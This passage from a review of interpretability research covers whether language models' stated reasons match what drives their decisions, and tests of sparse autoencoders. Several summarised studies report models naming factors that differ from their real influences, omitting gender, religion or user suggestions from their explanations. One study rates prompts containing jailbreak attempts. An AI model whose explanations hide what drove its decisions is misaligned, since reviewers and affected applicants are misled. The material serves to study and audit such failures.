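Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, test these lists using only the model's inputs and outputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model a fixed set of factor names to choose from.
2. Record its decision and the three factors it names.
3. Change one factor, leave the rest alone, and run the model several times. The share of runs in which the decision changes is the factor's necessity score.
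4. Keep that factor, mask the others, and run the model several times. The share of runs in which the decision stays the same is its sufficiency score.
5. Do the same for the factors the model didn't name, and compare.

The fixed names make it clear which entry to change. They also make the models' lists more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. When Pawar and colleagues repeated a question about financial advisors, 93% of the positions in the lists changed if models could use their own words, compared with 24% if the names were fixed.

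Pawar and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a model matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors, using 18 entries such as age, income and financial goals. In the second, it rated 100 invented prompts for risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as an attempt to get round a model's safety rules (a jailbreak). The researchers ran each altered input three times.

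Four of the eight models are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 makes up half of every average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Average result | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
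| An unnamed factor beat a named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat a named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations compare the order in which the model named its three factors with the order of their scores. A perfect match gives 1, a random order gives 0 on average, and swapping two neighbours gives 0.5. The advisor lists were therefore ordered better than random, but on average worse than if every list had one such swap. Correlations for single models ranged from 0.014 (Haiku 4.5, necessity, prompts) to 0.755 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, sufficiency, prompts).

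The 58% figure comes from a strict test. A list fails if any unnamed factor scores higher than the weakest of the three named ones, even if the list includes the two strongest factors. Chance probably inflates the figure too, because each score rests on three runs and any of the 15 unnamed factors could score well by luck. Even so, the strongest unnamed factor had an average necessity of 0.698, which is below the first named factor's 0.731 but above the second's 0.583 and the third's 0.482.

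The lower rates for prompts are not comparable, because there was much less to leave out. If a prompt has three risky passages and the model names all three, it can't have omitted a stronger one. But in the lists for prompts, models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. Counting the stated reasons would therefore mislead a reviewer about what drives the ratings.

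Asking a second model to confirm the list doesn't help much. In the advisor task, different models tended to name the same factors, and their agreement on the order of shared factors averaged 0.873. Their lists matched one another far better than they matched the measurements.

As GPT-5.4's reasoning effort rose from none to low, medium and high, the share of advisor lists that omitted a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% to 60%, 48% and 40%. For prompts, it fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the named factors improved less steadily. In the advisor task, its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.428 and 0.452, then fell to 0.353. Pawar and colleagues also tried prompts that told models to imagine changing each factor or to criticise their own lists, but neither helped consistently.

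### Effects that single changes miss

Testing one factor at a time can miss factors that change the decision only when they change together. The earlier applicant had two correct explanations, {income, no debt} and {income, group A}. Debt and group would each get a necessity score of 0, although she would be refused if both changed. Testing pairs would reveal this, but with 18 factors there are 153 pairs to test.

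The sufficiency score has a similar weakness. "Income, debt, years employed" might be sufficient together even if each factor scores 0 alone. To test whether the list is sufficient, a tester should keep all three factors together, which takes no more queries than keeping one.

A factor's measured necessity also depends on the replacement value. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the value of the first-named factor in the advisor task with the most different permitted value, the factor's average necessity was 0.573, compared with 0.412 for a similar value. For prompts, the figures were 0.706 and 0.311. Their rule for choosing the most different value also changes some clients' values much more than others'. On a ten-point scale it turns 1 into 10 but 5 into 6, so a factor can look unimportant for a client in the middle of the scale only because its value barely changed.

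The sufficiency test for advisors replaces 17 of 18 entries with a marker for "unknown", so it has the problem of unnatural inputs described in the previous section. All the clients and prompts were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to real ones.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) estimates each factor's influence from many decisions rather than from a single altered input. The language models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. A simple statistical model fitted to these choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. In 61.0% of cases, the attribute that the language model named as most important was also the most important according to the statistical model. That is less impressive than it sounds, because at most three attributes could favour the chosen option, so a guess among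 those would match at least a third of the time.

Some mismatches were near-ties. The disagreement rate was 42.0% where the top two attributes were closest in influence and 11.0% where they were furthest apart. But Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches directly, and removing the statistical model's attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the language model named, so the statistical model was evidently the better guide to what affected the choice, at least in these cases.

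### When the omitted factor is a social group

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, traits and age, but never gender.

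Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for attributes that affect a model's decisions on hiring, university admissions and loans but that the model rarely mentions. One language model suggested attributes that might matter, and the researchers compared two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. They counted how many applications the tested model approved only in the first version and how many only in the second. They flagged the attribute if these counts differed significantly and the tested model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where its decision changed.

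On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one version but outweighed by good credit in the other. A list of the factors it named would include debt both times, so comparing the lists wouldn't reveal that it had weighed debt differently.

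Arcuschin and colleagues flagged effects of 1.5 to 6 points across seven models. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial effects favoured minorities. They warn that an edit can change more than the intended attribute, and discarded 42% of the suggested attributes for this reason.

An edit can also change too little. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that models could infer ethnicity from the languages on an anonymised résumé, and that hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. If a tester changes only the name, the model may still be able to infer the person's ethnicity or gender, and the tester may wrongly conclude that these don't affect the decision. Tan and colleagues also report that asking for explanations may increase the bias, so the test should use the same prompt as the real decisions.

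Sometimes a person's group affects the decision through a reason the model does state. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models gave patients with identical neurological symptoms different levels of urgency depending on gender. The models tended to choose a less urgent diagnosis, a type of raised pressure in the skull that is most common in younger women. The gap disappeared for patients aged 65. If a model gives this diagnosis as its reason, the explanation may be accurate, but the reader won't learn that gender helped determine the diagnosis.

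Models' explanations also often omit suggestions from the user. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) counted a suggestion as influential if a model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but at most once in four runs without it. Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its acknowledgements gave little indication of which suggestions had influenced its answers.

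Training can make a model's reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to state whether the suggestion had changed its answer, using labels obtained by rerunning the model. Its average accuracy across influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 0.49, about the level of chance, to 0.86. But a version trained only on user suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search tools, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. A model that reports one kind of influence well may therefore still omit others.

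### Evidence that the explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that researchers have concentrated too much on failures. They gave other language models a decision by one of 18 models and asked them to predict its decision on a similar real case, first without its explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

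gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third, because 10 of the 30 percentage points of error are removed. The 18 models had gains of 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations also helped people, but the size of the benefit depended on how the question was altered.

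This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information, but most of that information doesn't depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanations with ones from an unrelated model that had given the same answers, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

When the task was to predict people's incomes, such misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when none of them did. This seems to conflict with Arcuschin and colleagues' results, but an effect on a few decisions in a hundred could easily be too small to show in an average like this. Mayne and colleagues themselves found a case involving gender. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to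 intervene. When the genders were swapped, it chose to have the car swerve into the men.

A loan officer can therefore read the model's explanations to get a rough idea of how it will treat similar applicants, but checking for discrimination requires changing the applications and running the model again.

### A test with twelve queries

Suppose the refused applicant is self-employed, and a loan officer suspects that this counted against her. The officer asks about four versions of her form, three times each:

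| Version of the form | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Original | 3 of 3 |
| Years employed changed from 2 to 10 | 3 of 3 |
| Self-employed changed to salaried | 0 of 3 |
| Only income, debt and years employed kept | 1 of 3 |

In these made-up results, years employed has a necessity score of 0 and type of employment has a score of 1. The three named factors together have a sufficiency score of 1/3. The list left out type of employment, which reversed the decision, and included years employed, which made no visible difference.

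Each query should start a new conversation so that the model's earlier answers are not in its context. The three runs of the original form show whether the decision is stable. If the model refused the applicant in only two of them, the other results would be much harder to interpret. A borderline applicant is a better choice for the test, because no single change is likely to reverse the decision on a very weak application.

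Three runs can reveal a large effect but can't rule one out. If changing years employed reversed half of the model's answers, there would still be a one-in-eight chance of seeing no reversal in three runs. The officer should repeat that part of the test and try a different replacement value before concluding that years employed doesn't matter.

The test also covers only one applicant. If changing an applicant's religion reversed 3.7% of a model's decisions, even a test on ten applicants would show no reversal about 69% of the time. This is why Arcuschin and colleagues needed up to 2,500 applications to find effects of this size.

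## Testing a small set of internal features against the full model

An analyst needs access only to the language model's inputs and outputs to change an application and rerun the model. An analyst who can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, can look there for the reasons behind a refusal. Suppose an analyst does this for one refused applicant and lists six internal features, with labels such as "irregular income" and "recent default".

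Small sets of internal features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Information can be lost at two steps, because the autoencoder doesn't capture everything in the activations and the analyst shows only some of the features the autoencoder found.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer as a vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each vector has 2,304 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it usually responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so it gives each concept a direction and adds up the directions of the concepts that are present. For example, *Sparse but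 Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the vector for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

An autoencoder tries to recover the terms of this sum in three steps:

1. Encoding: it multiplies the vector x by a learned matrix and adds an offset, which gives every feature in the dictionary a score.
2. Selection: it keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
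3. Reconstruction: it multiplies each feature's direction d_j by that feature's remaining score z_j and adds up the results, along with a fixed offset b.

x̂ = b + Σ z_j d_j

Training adjusts the matrix, the directions and the offsets to minimize the average squared error ‖x − x̂‖². This version, called TopK, keeps the k highest scores for each token. BatchTopK instead keeps the highest scores across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more than k features. JumpReLU keeps every score above a learned threshold.

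A larger k lowers the error but gives the analyst more features to read. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and kept between 80 and 320 per token. Even at 80, the analyst's six features would be a small fraction of those active on a single token, and a loan application has hundreds of tokens.

The standard measure of reconstruction is

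explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average vector scores 0.

### The substitution test

A reconstruction can be very close to the original vector and still lose the small part that the decision depends on. The substitution test checks for this by replacing x with x̂, running the remaining layers and comparing the outputs. Fidelity is the simplest comparison for the lender's decisions.

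For text in general, researchers usually compare the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, use a common score:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.4, and replacing x with zeros raises it to 10, then the loss recovered is 95%. This percentage overstates the quality of the reconstruction, because replacing x with zeros damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao and colleagues that GPT-4, with a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A report should therefore give the rise in loss as well as the percentage.

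### What the features leave unexplained

The reconstruction error is e = x − x̂. Since x̂ + e equals x, a tester can leave e in the model and remove only chosen features. The model's output stays the same until the tester removes a feature, so any change comes from the removed features.

Suppose the lender's model gives the applicant a 0.90 probability of refusal. Removing the analyst's six features while keeping e lowers it to 0.80. Removing only e, which is the same as the substitution test, lowers it to 0.55. In this case e, which nobody has described, matters more to the refusal than the six features do.

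Researchers handle the error in a similar way when they map circuits, the chains of features through which a model reaches an output. An attribution graph is a circuit map for a single prompt. Its nodes are features at different layers, and each arrow carries an estimate of how much one node raises or lowers another node or the output. Additional error nodes hold the part that the features miss. If the features raise the refusal score by 3 points and the error nodes raise it by 2, the features account for 60% of the increase and the rest is unexplained. Anyone shown such a graph should ask for this share, because a diagram of the named features looks complete without it. O'Neill and colleagues regard error nodes as only a partial improvement, since much of the error has structure that an autoencoder could in principle have learned.

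Leaving the error in place also lets researchers test features one at a time. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, did this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the model Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. One ranking ordered features by how they vary with the answer across many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

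Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their main results, but those results are similar. They estimated each feature's effect from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations:

estimated effect = average over prompts of (change to the activations · gradient of the output)

For single features whose removal changed the output, the gradient estimate got the direction of the change right in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear model fitted to activations and outputs was right in only 17% to 35%. This is worse than chance, probably because the linear model used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active earlier in the prompt. The gradient estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the analyst should still remove each of the six features and report what happens.

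### Good reconstructions from wrong features

Nobody has a list of the concepts a real model uses, so nobody can check an autoencoder's dictionary against one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

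When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders each explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions (BatchTopK found 3). TopK found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, the most common direction appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

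This is possible because, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different sets of 20 directions add up to nearly the same vector. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, whose concepts aren't independent of one another as these directions were. But the experiment shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee correct features.

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct better than the true one if k is too small. Suppose the concepts "mortgage" and "house" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present in 80% of texts, "house" is alone in the other 20%, and k is 1, so the autoencoder can use only one feature per text. With the true directions, it loses one concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.8. If it replaces the "house" direction with one halfway between the two, it reconstructs the joint cases perfectly and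 has a squared error of 0.5 when "house" is alone. The average falls to 0.1, but the autoencoder no longer has a feature for "house".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect with 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder limited to 5 active features had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. They also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the true directions even if it starts there. Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a minus sign, so a feature for French poetry could contain a small negative component for Harry Potter.

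In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, setting k too low corrupted every feature, whereas many features were still correct when k was too high. Training an autoencoder with a smaller k to get a more compact explanation can therefore make its features less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the k that minimises the average absolute similarity between pairs of feature directions, because mixed features share components, which raises this average. The average was lowest at the correct k on artificial data, and on Gemma-2-2B it was lowest where the autoencoder was best at detecting known concepts. They conclude that most autoencoders in use have too low a k.

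### Comparison with random features

On a real model, researchers can at least test whether a trained autoencoder scores better than one with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines. The first has fixed, random feature directions and learns only when each one should activate. The second starts with random directions and can adjust them slightly, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The third has a random encoder and learns only the thresholds and the directions, so what each feature responds to is largely random.

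The table gives results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active features. "Concept detection" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best one or five features to recognise a concept such as a text's topic or sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. "Targeted editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

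| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Concept detection, one feature | Concept detection, five features | Targeted editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Slightly adjusted directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature from the texts that activated it most, then predict from the description which other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained autoencoder and 88% for the one with slightly adjusted directions. So a clear label such as "irregular income" is weak evidence that the autoencoder found a concept the model uses.

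Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines match trained autoencoders. Across all their tests, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 of one-feature detection and 20 of 30 of editing. The two baselines with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The baseline that comes closest isn't very random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, which can point almost anywhere. Still, a high score means little unless the report also gives the score of a random baseline.

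### Two autoencoders with different features

Training starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. If the features belong to the model, two autoencoders that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, paired up the features of two such autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. With training on the Pile, a large collection of text, these were the shares:

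| Model | Shared features |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% |
| Llama 1B | 58% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% |
| Llama 3B | 22% |
| Llama 8B | 11% |

A second analyst with the same model and the same data could therefore give the lender a largely different list. Cho and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar training text was the cause, so they tried text the model had written itself. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features were shared with this text, compared with 13% with a set of instructions and answers. On most other models, though, the model's own text did no better than ordinary web text, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation.

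Too little training data may be another cause. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched one in the 500-million-token autoencoder rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. The loss recovered was already close to its final level at 25 million tokens, even though most features still had no close match. Loose matches can be meaningless. In one pair with a similarity of around 0.5, the feature from the autoencoder trained on less data responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while the other feature responded to mathematical expressions and code.

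The instability may be less serious than it looks from these numbers. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that seed-dependent features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them cover much the same part of the activation space across seeds. To account for the instability, an analyst can train a second autoencoder with a new seed and mark which of the six features reappear.

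### Rare concepts

Training minimises average error, so an autoencoder gains about 600 times as much from learning a concept that appears in one text in 16 as from learning an equally strong one that appears in one text in 10,000. O'Neill and colleagues cite two examples of missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text had no features for a chat model's refusals, while those trained on chats did.

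A concept missing from the features may still be in the reconstruction error, e. To look for such concepts, O'Neill and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts e from x. If the prediction is good, the error still contains simple directions that the autoencoder could have learned. They found more of this structure in the errors of Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, than in those of autoencoders they trained only on medical questions and answers. The medical autoencoders also explained 15 to 20% more variance, and had features for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear. On the same kind of text, Gemma Scope's features included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an".

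Descriptions of those general features scored high, such as 0.98 out of 1 for "often". A feature can therefore be easy to describe but useless for the question at hand. The medical autoencoders have a different limit, because someone has to know in advance which domain matters.

A tester who suspects that a concept is missing can check for it directly. Suppose 2% of the lender's applications mention a guarantor. The tester collects a few hundred of these and a few hundred similar ones without a guarantor, then trains three simple classifiers to tell them apart, one using the activations, one using the autoencoder's features and one using the error. If the classifiers are right 95% of the time with the activations, 55% with the features and 90% with the error, the model represents guarantors but the dictionary doesn't. The tester should also run the substitution test on these applications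 alone, since an overall average could hide a failure on them.

### A certificate for the substitution test

A substitution test on a sample leaves open how the model would do on new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a guarantee in the form of an upper bound on the original model's loss, calculated by way of the autoencoder. They first collect every feature that becomes active in one set of text, which gives a pool. On N new inputs, they then run the model with a reconstruction that uses only features in the pool. With probability at least 1 − δ,

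R(M) ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δη̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

R(M) is the original model's average loss on all text of this kind, and R̂ is the measured loss with the reconstruction. The gap ε̂ is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with an unrestricted reconstruction. The term η̂ is the share of new inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The two square-root terms account for the limited sample size.

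For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, R̂ is 6.21 bits, ε̂ is 0.92, Δη̂ is 0.05 and the allowance for the sample is 0.75. The bound is therefore about 7.92 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, which is 16.97 bits here.

The guarantee holds only if the model, the autoencoder and the pool are fixed before the test, and the inputs are independent samples from the text the guarantee is meant to cover. The loss must also have a maximum, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's predicted probabilities with equal probabilities for all tokens. The table gives their results for several layers of Llama-3-8B, whose own loss is 5.29 bits. The last column is the value the bound approaches as the sample grows.

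| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Same most likely token | Limit of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 1% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 15% | 19.3 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18% | 17.0 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 47% | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67% | 7.2 |

The bound can become informative from layer 20 on, but falls just short at layer 16. Even at layer 20, the model with the reconstruction agrees with the original on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. Beating uniform guessing is a very low standard, so a lender would learn more from the agreement column than from the certificate.

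The poor results for early layers are partly due to the set-up. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token, although the Llama autoencoders were built to use 192. A stricter version of the certificate for layer 30 needed about 774,000 inputs to become informative with 16 features, 5,000 with 64, and 1,000 with 128. Errors in early layers also grew as they passed through the rest of the network. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2 Small.

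One advantage of the certificate over average loss is that it is sensitive to missing rare features. At layer 30, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens, about 14% of the dictionary. The loss with the reconstruction hardly changed, even though 88.5% of new inputs needed at least one removed feature. The bound rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits, because it assumes the worst case for every such input. The bound greatly overstates the average effect, but the nearly unchanged average loss doesn't show that each removed feature was unimportant in the few texts where it appeared. The certificate doesn't cover what the features mean, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside.

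### Concepts in image models

Explanations of image classifiers make similar claims. A concept-based explanation finds directions in a network's internal space, illustrates each with pieces of pictures, such as wheels or windows, and states how important each concept is for a class. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper for the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, test whether these concepts and importances add up to the network's answer:

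predicted score for a class = Σ (importance of concept × strength of concept in the picture)

The test compares the predicted scores with the network's own scores for every class, including those the network didn't choose. Adding up the importances is a reasonable test because a reader can do little else with a list of concepts and importances. Some earlier tests translated the concepts back into activations and ran the rest of the network, so the network did much of the calculation that a reader would have to do.

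Kumar and Ahuja checked these tests on an explanation they knew to be perfect, the network's own final weights, and then on versions with parts replaced by random numbers. One earlier test still gave a perfect score when the importances were random, because it never used them. Another, which trains a small network to do the translation, reproduced 9% of decisions from the perfect explanation and 97.6% from a completely random one. In their own test, the error in the predicted probabilities rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.86 with random importances and 0.88 with everything random. On this scale, 1 means no overlap between the two sets of probabilities.

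They then compared seven methods on a network that recognises about a hundred kinds of object, with five concepts per class:

| Method | Same top class | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. This is fair if the user wants to know how confident the network is or which label it ranks second. A user who only wants to know why a picture got its label could reasonably accept an explanation that predicts the label 99% of the time. Most of these methods find the concepts for each class from pictures of that class alone, so they do badly on other classes. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD also can't account for a class's full score without adding a remainder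 that the user never sees, similar to an error node.

Adding concepts didn't reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, the autoencoder improved and then fluctuated, and the other four barely improved or got worse. The test works only on a network's last layer, where the scores are a weighted sum, so it can't check features from the middle of a language model.

### Features that work for a specific task

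Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can reply that they don't need a complete or unique dictionary. Someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, for example, needs only a few features that make this possible, and can test them by attempting the removal. Researchers have also used such features to find an objective that others had deliberately planted in a model (described in a later section). Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, and don't reject the method.

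Guo and colleagues provide good evidence for this more modest use. They found that removing features chosen by their estimated effect on the output changed the output on new prompts more than removing features chosen by correlation. Ghosh and colleagues recommend matching the test to the purpose. They think an autoencoder trained on little data is often good enough for reconstruction and many other standard tests, but they want reproducibility checked explicitly whenever someone draws conclusions from individual features.

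Testing whether a feature is useful for a task also requires comparing it with simpler tools. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which other methods did better than autoencoders at practical tasks. To detect irregular income, the lender could train an ordinary classifier on the activations from a few hundred labelled applications and compare it with the analyst's feature. If the classifier is more accurate, and removing its direction changes refusals more than removing the feature does, the lender should use the classifier. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

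## Measuring fidelity group by group

Even a few disagreements can make an explanation useless for a small group. Suppose the lender uses a simple rule to explain its original model and compares the two on 1,000 past applications. They disagree on 40, so fidelity is 96%. If 25 of those 40 applications came from the 50 self-employed applicants, fidelity is 50% for the self-employed and 98.4% for everyone else. A manager who used the rule to predict the model's decisions about self-employed people would do no better than tossing a coin.

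To find this out, an analyst only needs to know who belongs to which group, and doesn't have to wait and see who repays.

### Two fidelity gaps

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, define two measures of how unevenly an explanation fits different groups:

maximum gap from average = largest value, over all groups, of (overall fidelity − the group's fidelity)

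mean gap between groups = average, over all pairs of groups, of |one group's fidelity − the other's|

The lender's stand-in has a maximum gap from average of 46 percentage points and a mean gap between groups of 48.4.

Either number can be small even when one group is explained badly. With two groups, the gap from average equals the gap between the groups times the better-explained group's share of the cases, so it shrinks when the badly explained group is large. The mean gap can shrink when there are many groups. If one group out of ten has a fidelity of 50% and the other nine have 98%, the mean gap is only 9.6 points, because 36 of the 45 pairs have no gap. A report should therefore list every group's fidelity and number of cases.

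### How large the gaps are

Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks on four datasets and explained them with LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case; an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature; and a small decision tree. Each cell of the table gives the maximum gap from average, followed by the mean gap between groups, both in percentage points.

| Prediction (groups) | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
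|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (sex) | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam (five racial groups) | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending (race) | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise their results as gaps of up to 7% between groups, but LIME's gap between men and women on the income data is almost three times that. The ratio between LIME's two numbers implies that the worse-explained group made up about two thirds of the cases, so it must be the men, who are the majority in this dataset. It therefore isn't safe to check only minorities.

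SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had no fidelity gap between groups when it used every feature, because its weights then add up to the model's output by construction. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited both SHAP and LIME to some of the features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. The effect varied for the additive models and trees. Shortening an explanation can therefore reduce fidelity more for some groups than for others.

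*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for lists of important features, using a milder version of the sufficiency test. Dai and colleagues added a little random noise to every feature outside the list and measured how much the model's prediction changed. Across three datasets and six explanation methods, differences between groups were more likely when the model was a neural network than when it was linear. SHAP was among the methods most prone to these differences. This is consistent with SHAP's perfect score in the other study, because Dai and colleagues tested only the features at the top of its list.

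Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) found gaps in language models too. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, they tested six methods that weight the words in a text, using four BERT-type models and GPT-2. Most test sentences came in pairs that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". They scored the weights on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and five other measures, and every method's scores differed significantly by gender on some of the models. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased text, so Dhaini and colleagues mainly blame the explanation methods. With over 1,600 sentences per gender, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

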